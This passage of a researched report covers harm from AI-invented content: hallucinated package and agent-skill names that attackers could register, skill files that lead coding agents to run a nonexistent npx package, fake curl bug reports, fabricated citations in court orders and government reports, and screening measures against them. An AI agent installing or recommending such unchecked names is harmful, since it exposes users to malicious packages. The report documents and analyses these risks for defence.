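Churilov's earlier versions reported rates roughly a quarter higher. Like İlter's first citation audit, they counted correct material as invented, in this case mostly import names such as `cv2`. They also counted some names that people had registered after the package lists used for checking were compiled.

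Small models that people run on their own computers may do worse. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and automatically checked every package in its code. If a check flagged a package, the model got a second attempt. After that, its code still included a flagged package for 73% of the 30 prompts most likely to make it invent a package, but for none of the 20 data engineering prompts.

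Half of the 179 flags were for names already on PyPI, so a simple registry lookup would have passed them. Raj and Sahu describe these names as lookalikes of real projects, but they did not audit the list, and it includes `skimage`, the correct import name for the package `scikit-image`. Their program flagged these names mainly because the registry listed no maintainers or no link to the project's code. Genuine new packages can lack both, and an attacker could supply a link.

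### Coding agents and the wrong search

A coding agent can install packages and run its own code, so it often sees the "404" error and can correct the name before a person reads the result. Churilov did not test agents. Agents also seem to add packages rarely. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that agents proposed to software projects. Only 1.3% of the changes, or about 350, added a new dependency, and three quarters of those specified a version. Agents mostly relied on libraries the project already had.

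Agents do worse with material that is newer than their training data. A "skill" is a small bundle of written instructions that teaches an agent a task, and users can download skills from public registries. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked 12 systems, eight of them agents, to recommend skills in response to 15,000 prompts. Depending on the system, 6.5% to 62% of the distinct names recommended did not exist. Each name counted once however often a system repeated it, so these figures are not the share of recommendations that were wrong. Many of the prompts had no matching skill, so the right response to them was to recommend nothing.

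Nearly all of these systems could search the web and were instructed to. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a web search "runs the wrong check". One invented skill was named `visual-studio-code`. Searching for that name returns plenty of results about Microsoft's editor, but they don't show that anyone has published a skill with that name. When the team asked models whether particular skills existed, the models accepted real and invented names at nearly the same rate.

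First looking up candidates in a list of real skills reduced the average rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best system with this kind of protection found the right skill only about one time in six, and it was safe mostly because it usually recommended nothing.

Code repositories raise a similar problem because a GitHub project's address includes its owner's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending repositories.

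### Demonstrations and actual harm

Researchers have shown that packages with invented names can reach real projects. Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that chatbots had invented. Spracklen and colleagues report that people downloaded it and other code came to depend on it. Aikido says the Chinese technology company Alibaba was among those lucky that Lanyado claimed the name before an attacker did.

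In another case, an invented name spread before any researcher was involved. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, found 237 GitHub repositories that told agents to run `react-codeshift`, a package that had never existed. The name combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, much as a chimeric reference combines real publications. Eriksen traced all the copies to an October 2025 change that added 47 AI-written skills to one repository. Other users copied the files, and someone translated them into Japanese. Skill files are written in prose, so no compiler or test had looked up the name.

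Eriksen registered the package himself in January 2026 and left it empty. After the usual first-day burst of automatic downloads, it was downloaded one to four times a day for the next five days. He attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts don't identify who was downloading. None of the repositories was a major project, and nobody was harmed.

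The command in those files, `npx`, asks the user for permission before it downloads a package. But the prompt shows only the package's name and version, which don't help the user decide whether to install it. Eriksen writes that he would have approved the download, like everyone else.

Within about six months, outsiders had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the five models invented in Churilov's study. npm removed one for containing malware. Most of the others are ordinary published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect, and some may belong to researchers or defenders.

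Publishing the names didn't noticeably speed up their registration. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026, and by November people had registered 1 of its 104 names, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware. The registries had removed those packages, so a developer who tried to install one would probably have got an error or an empty placeholder. The malware may also have been unrelated to AI, since attackers were registering misspelled package names long before chatbots existed. Demonstrations, registrations and near misses are evidence of a real risk, but none of these studies identifies a developer who installed malware because a model invented its name.

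### Bug reports about functions that don't exist

Invented function names cause more trouble in text about code than in code itself. The free data-transfer program curl has up to 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. In May 2025, its maintainers received a report of a serious flaw in how it handled HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found that the function named in the report did not exist in curl and that the debugger output was fake (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

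A maintainer can search curl's code for a function name in seconds, but failing to find it doesn't prove the report is false. The reporter may have used a different version or described a real flaw but got the function's name wrong, and missing a real flaw in curl could do serious harm. Stenberg said he spent far too long on the report, partly because he had seen few such fakes at the time.

The reports took little effort to produce, and curl offered between $500 and $10,000 for a genuine vulnerability, but the maintainers had to check them. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports that were real had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

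The curl project first tried to make reporters more careful. A form asking whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

It is unclear how much the payments had mattered. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports but saw no comparable rise over the preceding year, and on 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the payments might not make much difference. The reports had improved by April, when he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem, although nearly every report now involved AI. About 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI.

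Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools are a more likely cause than curl's change of policy. A tool that can compile curl and trigger a suspected flaw gets the same automatic checks as a programmer. Those checks would expose an invented function before anyone sent a report.

The improvement did not reduce the maintainers' work, because curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. At those rates, the number of reports that did not describe a vulnerability rose by about three quarters, though more of them described ordinary bugs. The maintainers closed vulnerability reporting for all of July 2026 to recover. In October, Stenberg announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them severe. A person had to confirm that each flaw was real and decide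 how serious it was, which takes far longer than checking whether a function exists.

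## When the decision-maker does not check either

The curl maintainers confirm each reported flaw before they change the program, but a judge or official can act on a document without confirming anything in it. A fabricated citation can affect a decision in four steps, each more serious than the last:

1. The submitter sends on a document that contains it.
2. The decision-maker accepts the document without questioning it.
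3. The decision-maker relies on it as a reason for the decision.
4. It changes the outcome, meaning that the decision would have been different without it.

Written reasons usually show whether an error reached the third step. The fourth is much harder to establish, because it depends on what the decision-maker would have done without the error.

Most known cases stop at the first step, partly because Charlotin's database mostly records fakes that a judge spotted, and a judge who has spotted a fake won't rely on it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) has heard of incidents involving AI in court filings but does not systematically track them nationally.

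### A court order that cited two invented cases

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes a Georgia divorce in which a judge relied on invented law. Sufyan Esaam obtained the divorce in July 2022 after notifying his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which the law allows only after a diligent search for the other spouse. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not searched properly. The judge refused in an order that cited two cases that do not exist.

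Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted the order. American trial judges often sign orders prepared by one side, so a lawyer's mistake can easily become the court's. Lynch had already cited both cases in her response to Shahid's request, along with five others that also appear to be invented. The judge could have found the problem by looking up any citation in that response.

On appeal, Shahid pointed out the two fake cases in the order. Lynch ignored the point in her brief and offered 15 citations, seven to nonexistent cases and four to real cases unrelated to the argument. The appeals court fined her $2,500, the most it could impose, but made no finding about who had put the fake cases into the order.

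Shahid might well have lost her appeal if not for the two invented cases. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The invented cases rebutted that presumption, so the appeals court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It did not decide whether Esaam had searched diligently, so we can't tell whether the invented cases changed the original result.

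### False material from the judges' own staff

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders containing errors that their own staff had introduced with AI. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a class action against CorMedix. About three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about the opinion. According to Senator Grassley (2025), who asked both judges for an explanation, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted passages that were not in the cited decisions, and misstated how some cited cases had ended. The cited decisions were real, so finding the false quotations and misstated outcomes required opening the decisions, not just checking that they existed.

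Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued the other order on 20 July. It temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. MeriTalk reports that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who had no part in the dispute. Anyone with the case file and the statute could have found these errors. The defendants asked for a clarification, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July, after it had been binding for three days.

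Neals (2025) writes that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, despite a chambers rule against it that staff had been given only verbally. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the case file. Both judges say their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, and that in each case an early draft went out by mistake before that review.

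The two letters are not fully independent evidence. Both contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", which suggests shared help with the wording. Neither explains how an unreviewed draft became a court order. If the account is right, both chambers had a check that staff could bypass by filing the wrong document. We don't know whether the review would have caught the errors.

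Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August that again declined to dismiss the suit. Wingate maintains that his order's mistakes did not affect its core legal reasoning or the judgment. Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so nobody would cite them. That protects later litigants but makes the errors harder for outsiders to study, and Grassley asked the judges to restore the originals to the record.

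### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Israel's Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting fans in the ground. Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group had decided on 16 October to exclude them, after West Midlands Police recommended it.

In a written report to the group on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs had never played each other. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs (The Jewish Chronicle, 2025). Any list of results would have exposed the error, as would a call to London's Metropolitan Police, who would have policed the match.

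The invention came from Microsoft's Copilot, but the force did not admit this publicly until January. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that the source was "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that it was a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected himself by letter six days later. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee accepts that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, but criticises him for not finding out.

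The false match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in a report eight days after the decision. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, established this order from documents and recordings of the meetings. But the group's chair had described the 24 October meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed in place. The police watchdog, IOPC (2026), writes that the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". Given Cooke's dates, that could be true only of the decision to keep the ban.

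Other false claims probably mattered more. Disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax, had convinced the police that the club's fans were unusually dangerous. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about that disorder also came from Copilot. Some of the AI-sourced material was in a letter the police sent on 10 October, before the ban. The letter said "people were thrown into the river", and the later report blamed Maccabi fans. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter, apparently the victim of a pro-Palestinian group. It isn't public which false claims came from Copilot and which from misunderstanding or exaggeration.

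Someone had to read the official Dutch reports to establish what happened in Amsterdam, because a results page would not have settled it. The police had already reviewed those reports. Even having the right source did not always help. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the police account, but in the same session he told MPs he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence.

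On 9 October the advisory group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans, and the police replied with the inaccurate letter. In *Mata*, Castel's order to produce the cited decisions also brought in more invented text, but Castel, unlike the advisory group, checked what he received. The committee suggests that the group did not want to second-guess a partner organisation, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

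It is uncertain whether the false claims changed the outcome. The committee calls the police's view of Amsterdam the key factor behind the ban. But Cooke found that the police's oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, and the group also heard about likely protests. He concludes that the police showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed. If so, Copilot may have supplied claims that officers were already inclined to accept, and the force might have recommended a ban without those claims.

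### Invented books in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. On five pages, Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited a book about the welfare agency Centrelink by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford confirmed that the book does not exist. The report also cited an invented article by Carolyn Adams, and a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. According to a journalist's query in letters released with Rishniw (2025), Deloitte used Carney's article to justify design principles for the computer system, although the article argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare.

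The report also attributed two sentences about welfare debts to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders in *Amato*, a real case against the Australian government. The orders don't contain those sentences or have paragraphs with those numbers, and the report's citation for the case belongs to an unrelated migration case.

In a letter to the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to "complete and format citations". This differs from what happened in *Mata*, because an author can check every source during the research and then introduce fakes while tidying the footnotes, when the checking seems to be over. The explanation fits the Carney reference, which has the right author, journal and issue, better than it fits the Adams reference. Deloitte's apparent replacement for Adams's supposed article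 on social security is an article about Australia's information commissioner, so it is hard to see which real source the software was formatting.

Deloitte says its staff reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Emails later released by the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), show that three days before the final report, an official listed 11 footnotes with broken links under the heading "formatting issues". The department later checked each reference and found that at least six of those footnotes cited genuine sources. The invented books and articles had no links, so clicking on links could not expose them.

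Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the fakes after publication. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. A journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* raised the problem with the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report. The department then demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

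Deloitte delivered a corrected report in September and stated that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". That version also needed correcting, and the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes a further update in February 2026. It adds that the department has begun to address the review's urgent actions. The report therefore influenced the department's actions, but there is no sign that the invented references did.

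### Who found the errors

| Case | Who exposed the error | Time taken | Did the false material change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia divorce order | The wife, on appeal | Unknown | Unknown; new hearing ordered |
| CorMedix opinion | The defendants' lawyers | 22 days | No, the judge reached the same result |
| Mississippi school order | The defendants | At most 3 days | No, according to the judge |
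| Police report on Maccabi fans | A newspaper, after a leak | 30 days | The false match did not cause the original ban; other AI claims may have |
| Deloitte report | An academic and a newspaper | 7 weeks | No sign of it |

In each of the three court cases, an opponent exposed the errors. Opponents receive the decision, have a reason to read it closely and can ask a court to change it. The other two documents had no such reader. The *Sunday Times* questioned the leaked police report on 23 November, 17 days after the match, when it was too late to undo the ban if the errors had affected it.

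Looking up citations was only one of the ways people found these errors. The CorMedix defendants could tell that they had never made the statements attributed to them. Rudge knew his colleagues' work well enough to doubt the titles. The *Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police, who did not recognise parts of the account. In each case, the false material described somebody who could contradict it, and that person or a colleague saw the document. This depends on the document being published or leaked, so it would rarely work for a confidential briefing. It would also rarely work for a fake attributed to an author who doesn't exist.

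Internal checks did worse. Staff in both judges' chambers bypassed the review, and Deloitte's review caught only some of the errors. At West Midlands Police, some of the material in the report did not go through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Like the sanctions orders against lawyers, these five cases include only failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often internal checks work.

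Still, they give some reason to worry about decisions that nobody contests, such as routine grants of benefits or advice to a minister. An organisation can partly make up for the lack of an opponent by consulting the people who would object. West Midlands Police spoke to a national Jewish security charity before the ban but not to representatives of the local Jewish community. The committee thinks the force lost a chance to hear views that might have challenged its account of the Maccabi fans.

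### When the decision might be right anyway

People responsible for these errors often say the errors made no difference. Guildford told MPs that the West Ham match was "irrelevant", one item in a report of eight or nine pages. Deloitte and Wingate made similar arguments. All of them had an interest in saying so, but the argument can be correct, since a claim may be true even if its cited source is invented.

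Whether the reply works depends partly on how close the decision was. Suppose a panel excludes visiting fans if it puts the chance of serious disorder above 50%, and a false report doubles the odds in its estimate. An estimate of 20% would rise to 33%, and the panel would still admit the fans, but an estimate of 40% would rise to 57%, and the panel would exclude them. False evidence is most dangerous in close or disputed decisions, which are also when people look for extra support. West Midlands Police produced their longest written case after the ban had drawn heavy public criticism.

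CorMedix offers the best support for the reply, because the same judge decided the same question again without the false material. The test is imperfect because a judge may be reluctant to reverse his own published ruling. Deloitte's claim is also plausible, since much of its review was code analysis and interviews, and a missing law article would not change what the code does. But if Deloitte could replace an article on social security with one on a different subject without changing its findings, the original reference gave them little support. Readers who took the footnotes as scholarly backing were misled even if every recommendation was sound.

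For the police advice, the reply is strong on the invented match but weaker on Amsterdam. There was a real danger, since the force had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. But this was largely a threat to the visiting fans, and it could have justified a different response, such as escorting them separately. Another true reason for concern is not enough if it supports a different decision.

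The reply is weakest in the Georgia case. A precedent is part of the legal basis for a ruling, so a court that cites only invented ones has given no valid legal ground for its decision. Real cases might have supported the same result, but Shahid could not answer an argument based on decisions that do not exist. The appeals court did not guess what the trial judge would have done without the invented cases.

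## Making the check part of submission

Most of these errors came to light only after someone had acted on the document. Courts, publishers and toolmakers are now trying to have sources checked earlier. Some ask submitters to vouch for their sources. Others refuse work that cites invented sources, scan submissions with software, or build research tools that look sources up themselves. Most of these measures are less than two years old, and there is very little data on error rates before and after them.

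### Signing that the sources exist

According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May 2026. Filers must now verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". *Commit or Abstain?* describes proposals in two other states. In Texas, people who sign filings would represent that the citations, quotations and holdings (what a court decided) are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed amending its rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

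The wording affects how much a signer has to check. The Texas proposal would make it a breach to invent the holding of a real case, but a Florida lawyer might read "accurately cited" as covering only the name, volume and page. California's rule would bind only lawyers, who make up a minority of the US entries in Charlotin's database.

A lawyer's signature under Rule 11 already certifies a reasonable inquiry, yet all five lawyers in *Lexos* signed without verifying the citations. Lawyers could easily treat a separate declaration as routine paperwork too, because the wording is the same on every filing and those who sign without checking usually suffer no consequence. Declarations can also be false. The self-represented litigant in *An v. Archblock* wrongly told the judge that he had confirmed his citations, and curl's question about AI use worked for only three or four reports.

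A declaration is more promising as a warning to people who don't know that chatbots invent cases. Liu and colleagues point out that courts' instructions for self-represented litigants, such as New Jersey's December 2024 guide, do not mention AI. They recommend that courts explain the risk and the possible sanctions, and give litigants easy tools for verifying citations. A specific declaration also makes it harder for a lawyer to plead ignorance later.

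Courts could make it harder to sign a filing without checking its citations by asking for a link to each decision in a public database, which signers would have to look up. A link is better evidence of a check than a copy of the decision, since ChatGPT generated the copies LoDuca filed in *Mata*. Signers would need another way to vouch for decisions available only in commercial databases.

### ACL's late rejections

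ACL 2026, a leading conference on natural language processing, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they cited non-existent references. The organisers had already rejected many submissions for this reason during peer review, and they found the rest while checking final versions for publication. According to ACL, an automated system flagged possible problems, and senior organisers confirmed by hand that the references did not exist. ACL's rule against non-existent references applies whether a person or a language model invented them.

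The organisers used the software at this stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. By then the reviewers had finished, and the organisers acknowledged that some authors might have made travel plans. Their statement doesn't mention an appeal. The authors lost their place at the conference but, according to an update, can resubmit their papers through the normal process.

The rejections kept over 100 affected papers out of the proceedings. By comparison, Sakai and colleagues found more than 100 such papers among those published at EMNLP 2025, another conference in the same field. We don't yet know whether the rejections will make authors more careful. A researcher could compare fabrication rates in submissions before and after the rejections, but would also need to track the rate at a similar conference without such a policy, because better models could lower the rate on their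 own.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a harsher penalty for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. arXiv bans these authors for one year, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their work before they can post it on arXiv.

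Dietterich told Nature that arXiv already penalised misconduct but until recently had no standard sanction for careless AI use. He said arXiv was publicising the new sanction as a deterrent, and defended its severity by asking what else authors who miss such simple errors are "not checking for". Moderators will consider appeals.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Banned authors can request reinstatement after the year, and arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only in some cases. Typically, the restriction ends after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report papers that are already online.

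arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. This gives each of them a reason to check instead of leaving the job to whoever wrote the reference list. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the group identify and punish the person responsible, though it might also suspend that person itself.

A scan costs about four cents, so even a much smaller penalty would make scanning worthwhile for any author who considered it. The ban's main effect may therefore be to make authors consider it. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer review company, objects that banned researchers will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this is no reason to let them post on arXiv. If Khalil is right, punishing the worst offenders only moves their fabricated references to other sites. But most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references, and many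 of their authors probably rely on arXiv enough for the threat of a ban to matter.

There is little evidence of results. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), citing a *Nature* report, says that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references but doesn't say how many. Submissions kept growing, from about 30,000 a month between March and July to 40,363 in September, according to Gault (2026). On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv still received a record 42,152 that month.

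These figures count papers, so they don't show whether authors are checking more. Zhao and colleagues' audit, which ends in 2025, could serve as a baseline if somebody repeats it.

The ban is hard to enforce. arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, and almost 4,000 papers were waiting in October. arXiv is testing moderation by language models, but Dietterich says deployment is a long way off. Scanning all of October's submissions at four cents each would cost only about $1,700, but someone would have to follow up on the flagged papers.

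### Screening at journals, conferences and courts

GPTZero screened the 2026 submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the company scanned more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 (1.3%) for people to check. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. The chairs rejected those with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many they rejected. At ten minutes per flag, checking all 9,000 citations by hand would have taken 1,500 hours.

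Publishers also screen the references in submissions. Frontiers' own software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though these include irrelevant and retracted sources, and some of the flags are wrong. IOP Publishing uses a tool from the company Grounded AI on submissions to all the journals it owns. In April 2025, Springer Nature introduced its own tool for detecting irrelevant references. According to *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025), the publisher's research integrity staff check flagged manuscripts by hand.

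Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses plagiarism software to find references that match published ones only partly or not at all, then looks up the suspicious ones herself. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references, a far higher share than Frontiers flags. She bars the authors from resubmitting the work. One journal in one month is a small sample, but Zhao and colleagues also found their highest rates on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

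For courts, Liu and colleagues propose screening documents at or before filing, so that clerks spend less time chasing invented citations and more time helping people without lawyers. Los Angeles County already uses AI tools developed with Stanford for a different task, screening default judgments for defects.

Grounded AI provides the nearest thing to a before-and-after rate. Its chief executive, Joe Shockman, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions as in published work. He infers that publishers catch a large proportion of them. But Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the published version, which seems to contradict his inference.

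Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only papers that journals published, whereas Shockman's comparison includes manuscripts that journals rejected. Journals may remove many fake references without checking them, by rejecting weak papers, much as arXiv's moderators do. Copy-editing also corrects broken identifiers and garbled titles, which lowers the number of flags without removing any fabrications. Shockman sells the tool, and the journals in his pilot programmes may have had unusually bad submissions.

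Existing checks miss some fabricated references. Naddaf and Quill had Grounded AI scan more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, all of which say they check references. They then examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. Sixty-five cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 remained unclear.

### When most flags are false

Even the most suspicious papers in a large sample therefore included many false alarms. The problem is worse for individual references, because so few of them are fabricated. Suppose a publisher scans 10,000 references and 0.3% of them are fabricated. Its checker catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of real references.

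- Of the 30 fabricated references, the checker flags about 29.
- Of the 9,970 real ones, it flags about 100.

Only about 22% of the flags are correct. In general, with a share p of references fabricated, recall r and false alarm rate f,

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table keeps recall at 95% and varies the other two.

| Fabricated references | False alarm rate | True flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Flags that are correct |
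|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 29 | 100 | 22% |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 29 | 10 | 74% |
| 2% | 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 2% | 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |

Many checkers have a false alarm rate above 1%. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested 13 independent checkers in *HALLMARK*, and the lowest rate was 4.3%. They estimate that if 2% of references were fabricated, the best of these checkers would find one fabrication for every six to ten flags. Combining several filters and databases can produce far fewer false alarms, as in Topaz and colleagues' biomedical audit, but it also misses more fabrications.

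At these rates, automatic penalties would punish many honest authors. With a 1% false alarm rate, a journal that rejected every flagged paper would reject 32% of papers with 39 genuine references. Penalising only papers with three or more flags would reduce this to 0.7%, or about 300 of arXiv's October submissions if all were honest. But it would also spare most offenders, whose papers usually contain only one or two fakes. For 99% of flags to be correct at the 0.3% rate, a checker could wrongly flag only about one real reference in 35,000.

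Checking each flag by hand removes most of the false ones, but the person checking can make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed two of the 100 false flags, about 6% of the confirmed fabrications would be genuine references. Authors therefore need a way to appeal even after a person has confirmed a flag.

### Who pays for false alarms

A false alarm burdens both the person who investigates it and the author under suspicion. Kim and colleagues describe every flag as an accusation against a named author. Sometimes errors in the publisher's records cause the false alarm. In *Testing Our Foundations*, coders examined 828 suspect references in computing education papers. The largest group, 229, were correct in the published PDF, but the publisher's database had recorded them differently.

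Authors who cite new or obscure work probably face more false alarms. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the share of real references that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged rose from 41% for older papers to 76% for papers from 2024 and 2025. Some of the references that Naddaf and Quill could not resolve were to articles in regional, non-English journals. A researcher who cites such journals might therefore have to defend valid references repeatedly.

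Organisers also disagree about what counts as an offence. A reference that gives the wrong venue for a real paper is inaccurate, but many people would not call it a hallucination. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of checkers depended on whether such errors counted. A conference needs to decide which errors count as offences before it punishes anyone.

Some organisations use software only to decide which papers people should look at. When a detector marked papers as largely AI-written, ICLR acted only if one of its senior reviewers found concrete evidence, such as a hallucinated reference. Others ask the author to respond. Wiley, for example, may ask authors to clarify minor reference problems. In its 2026 track for position papers, NeurIPS decided to reject 178 submissions outright over suspected AI writing and asked authors for evidence that people had contributed substantially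 to another 123.

For references, asking the author first takes little effort, because they can usually clear a false flag by sending a link. But authors may stop checking and rely on the journal. Even then, few fabrications would get through if the journal's software catches 95% of them and every author corrects the ones it flags. Not checking would do more harm with references to real papers that don't support the claim, because this kind of software can't catch them.

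### Tools that cite only what they retrieve

A research tool can prevent most invented references before anyone has to check them. Tay describes a common design for academic search tools. The program first retrieves records from an index of real papers and labels them R1, R2 and so on. A language model then writes an answer with these labels in place of references. Ordinary code compares every label with the list of retrieved records and sends the answer back to the model if any label doesn't match. The code then replaces the labels with references and links, so the model never writes a title or an identifier.

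Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. An automatic checker flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven referred to real works and had defects such as a missing DOI or an altered title. With no fakes in 100 references, the fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3%. Such tools can also retrieve and cite a fake paper if it has its own record in the index.

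In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis suggests a similar check, in which authors embed the official record for each DOI in the file they submit. A publisher's software could compare these records with the DOI registry and immediately flag the references that still need a person to check them. In some fields, most references would still need a manual check. For example, only 46% of the genuine machine learning references in Kim and colleagues' collection had a DOI.

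Tools also need to show clearly when a search finds nothing. Kim and colleagues found that AI agents with access to several databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks some real papers. A better display would list the databases searched and reserve its strongest warning for references that are missing from all of them or have details that conflict with the record.

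UNC Law Library reports that when Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both imported its text and added links to the citations in it. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both now put a warning at the top of decisions that discuss invented citations and leave those citations unlinked. Lexis also plans to show readers whether the case, the quotation or the holding is fictional.

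By June 2026, courts had cited *Mata* more than 250 times, but only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to illustrate the danger of fake citations. The labels may have helped, though the publicity also did. By contrast, Google Scholar's stub records can make a fake reference look more credible.

### Making people look before they accept

Links help only people who open them, and few did so in the experiments on chatbot citations. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people before they can accept a computer's answer, to make them think when they would otherwise agree automatically. It may delay the answer, ask for the user's own judgment first, or prompt the user to consider alternatives.

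*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. In an initial study, five students used an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. Some anchored on the chatbot's answer or trusted the tables too much. With the new design, six people with food science experience inspected evidence before seeing the answer and traced some discrepancies back to their source. Both studies were small and qualitative, so they don't measure how many errors the design prevents. Participants also couldn't detect missing information that neither they nor the system had.

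This limitation matters especially for fabricated citations. Someone can think carefully about *Varghese* for a minute and still not know whether it exists, so a pause has to include a lookup. For example, a writing program could open the record for each reference and prompt the author to confirm the match before inserting the reference. At 20 seconds each, checking 39 references would take 13 minutes.

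People may find even that annoying. Lee and colleagues note that such interruptions make software less pleasant to use. Users can also learn to click through them, as Eriksen said he would have done when `npx` asked for permission to install a package. The software would be less irritating if it confirmed exact matches silently and interrupted only for the rest. A similar design, which marked only where the AI's route went wrong, worked well in the small maze test.

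### Do errors move to real sources?

Some people worry that existence checks will replace invented sources with real ones that don't support the claim. These errors are harder to find, so readers might be worse off. Tay reaches a related conclusion about academic search tools, which almost never invent papers but can still misdescribe them.

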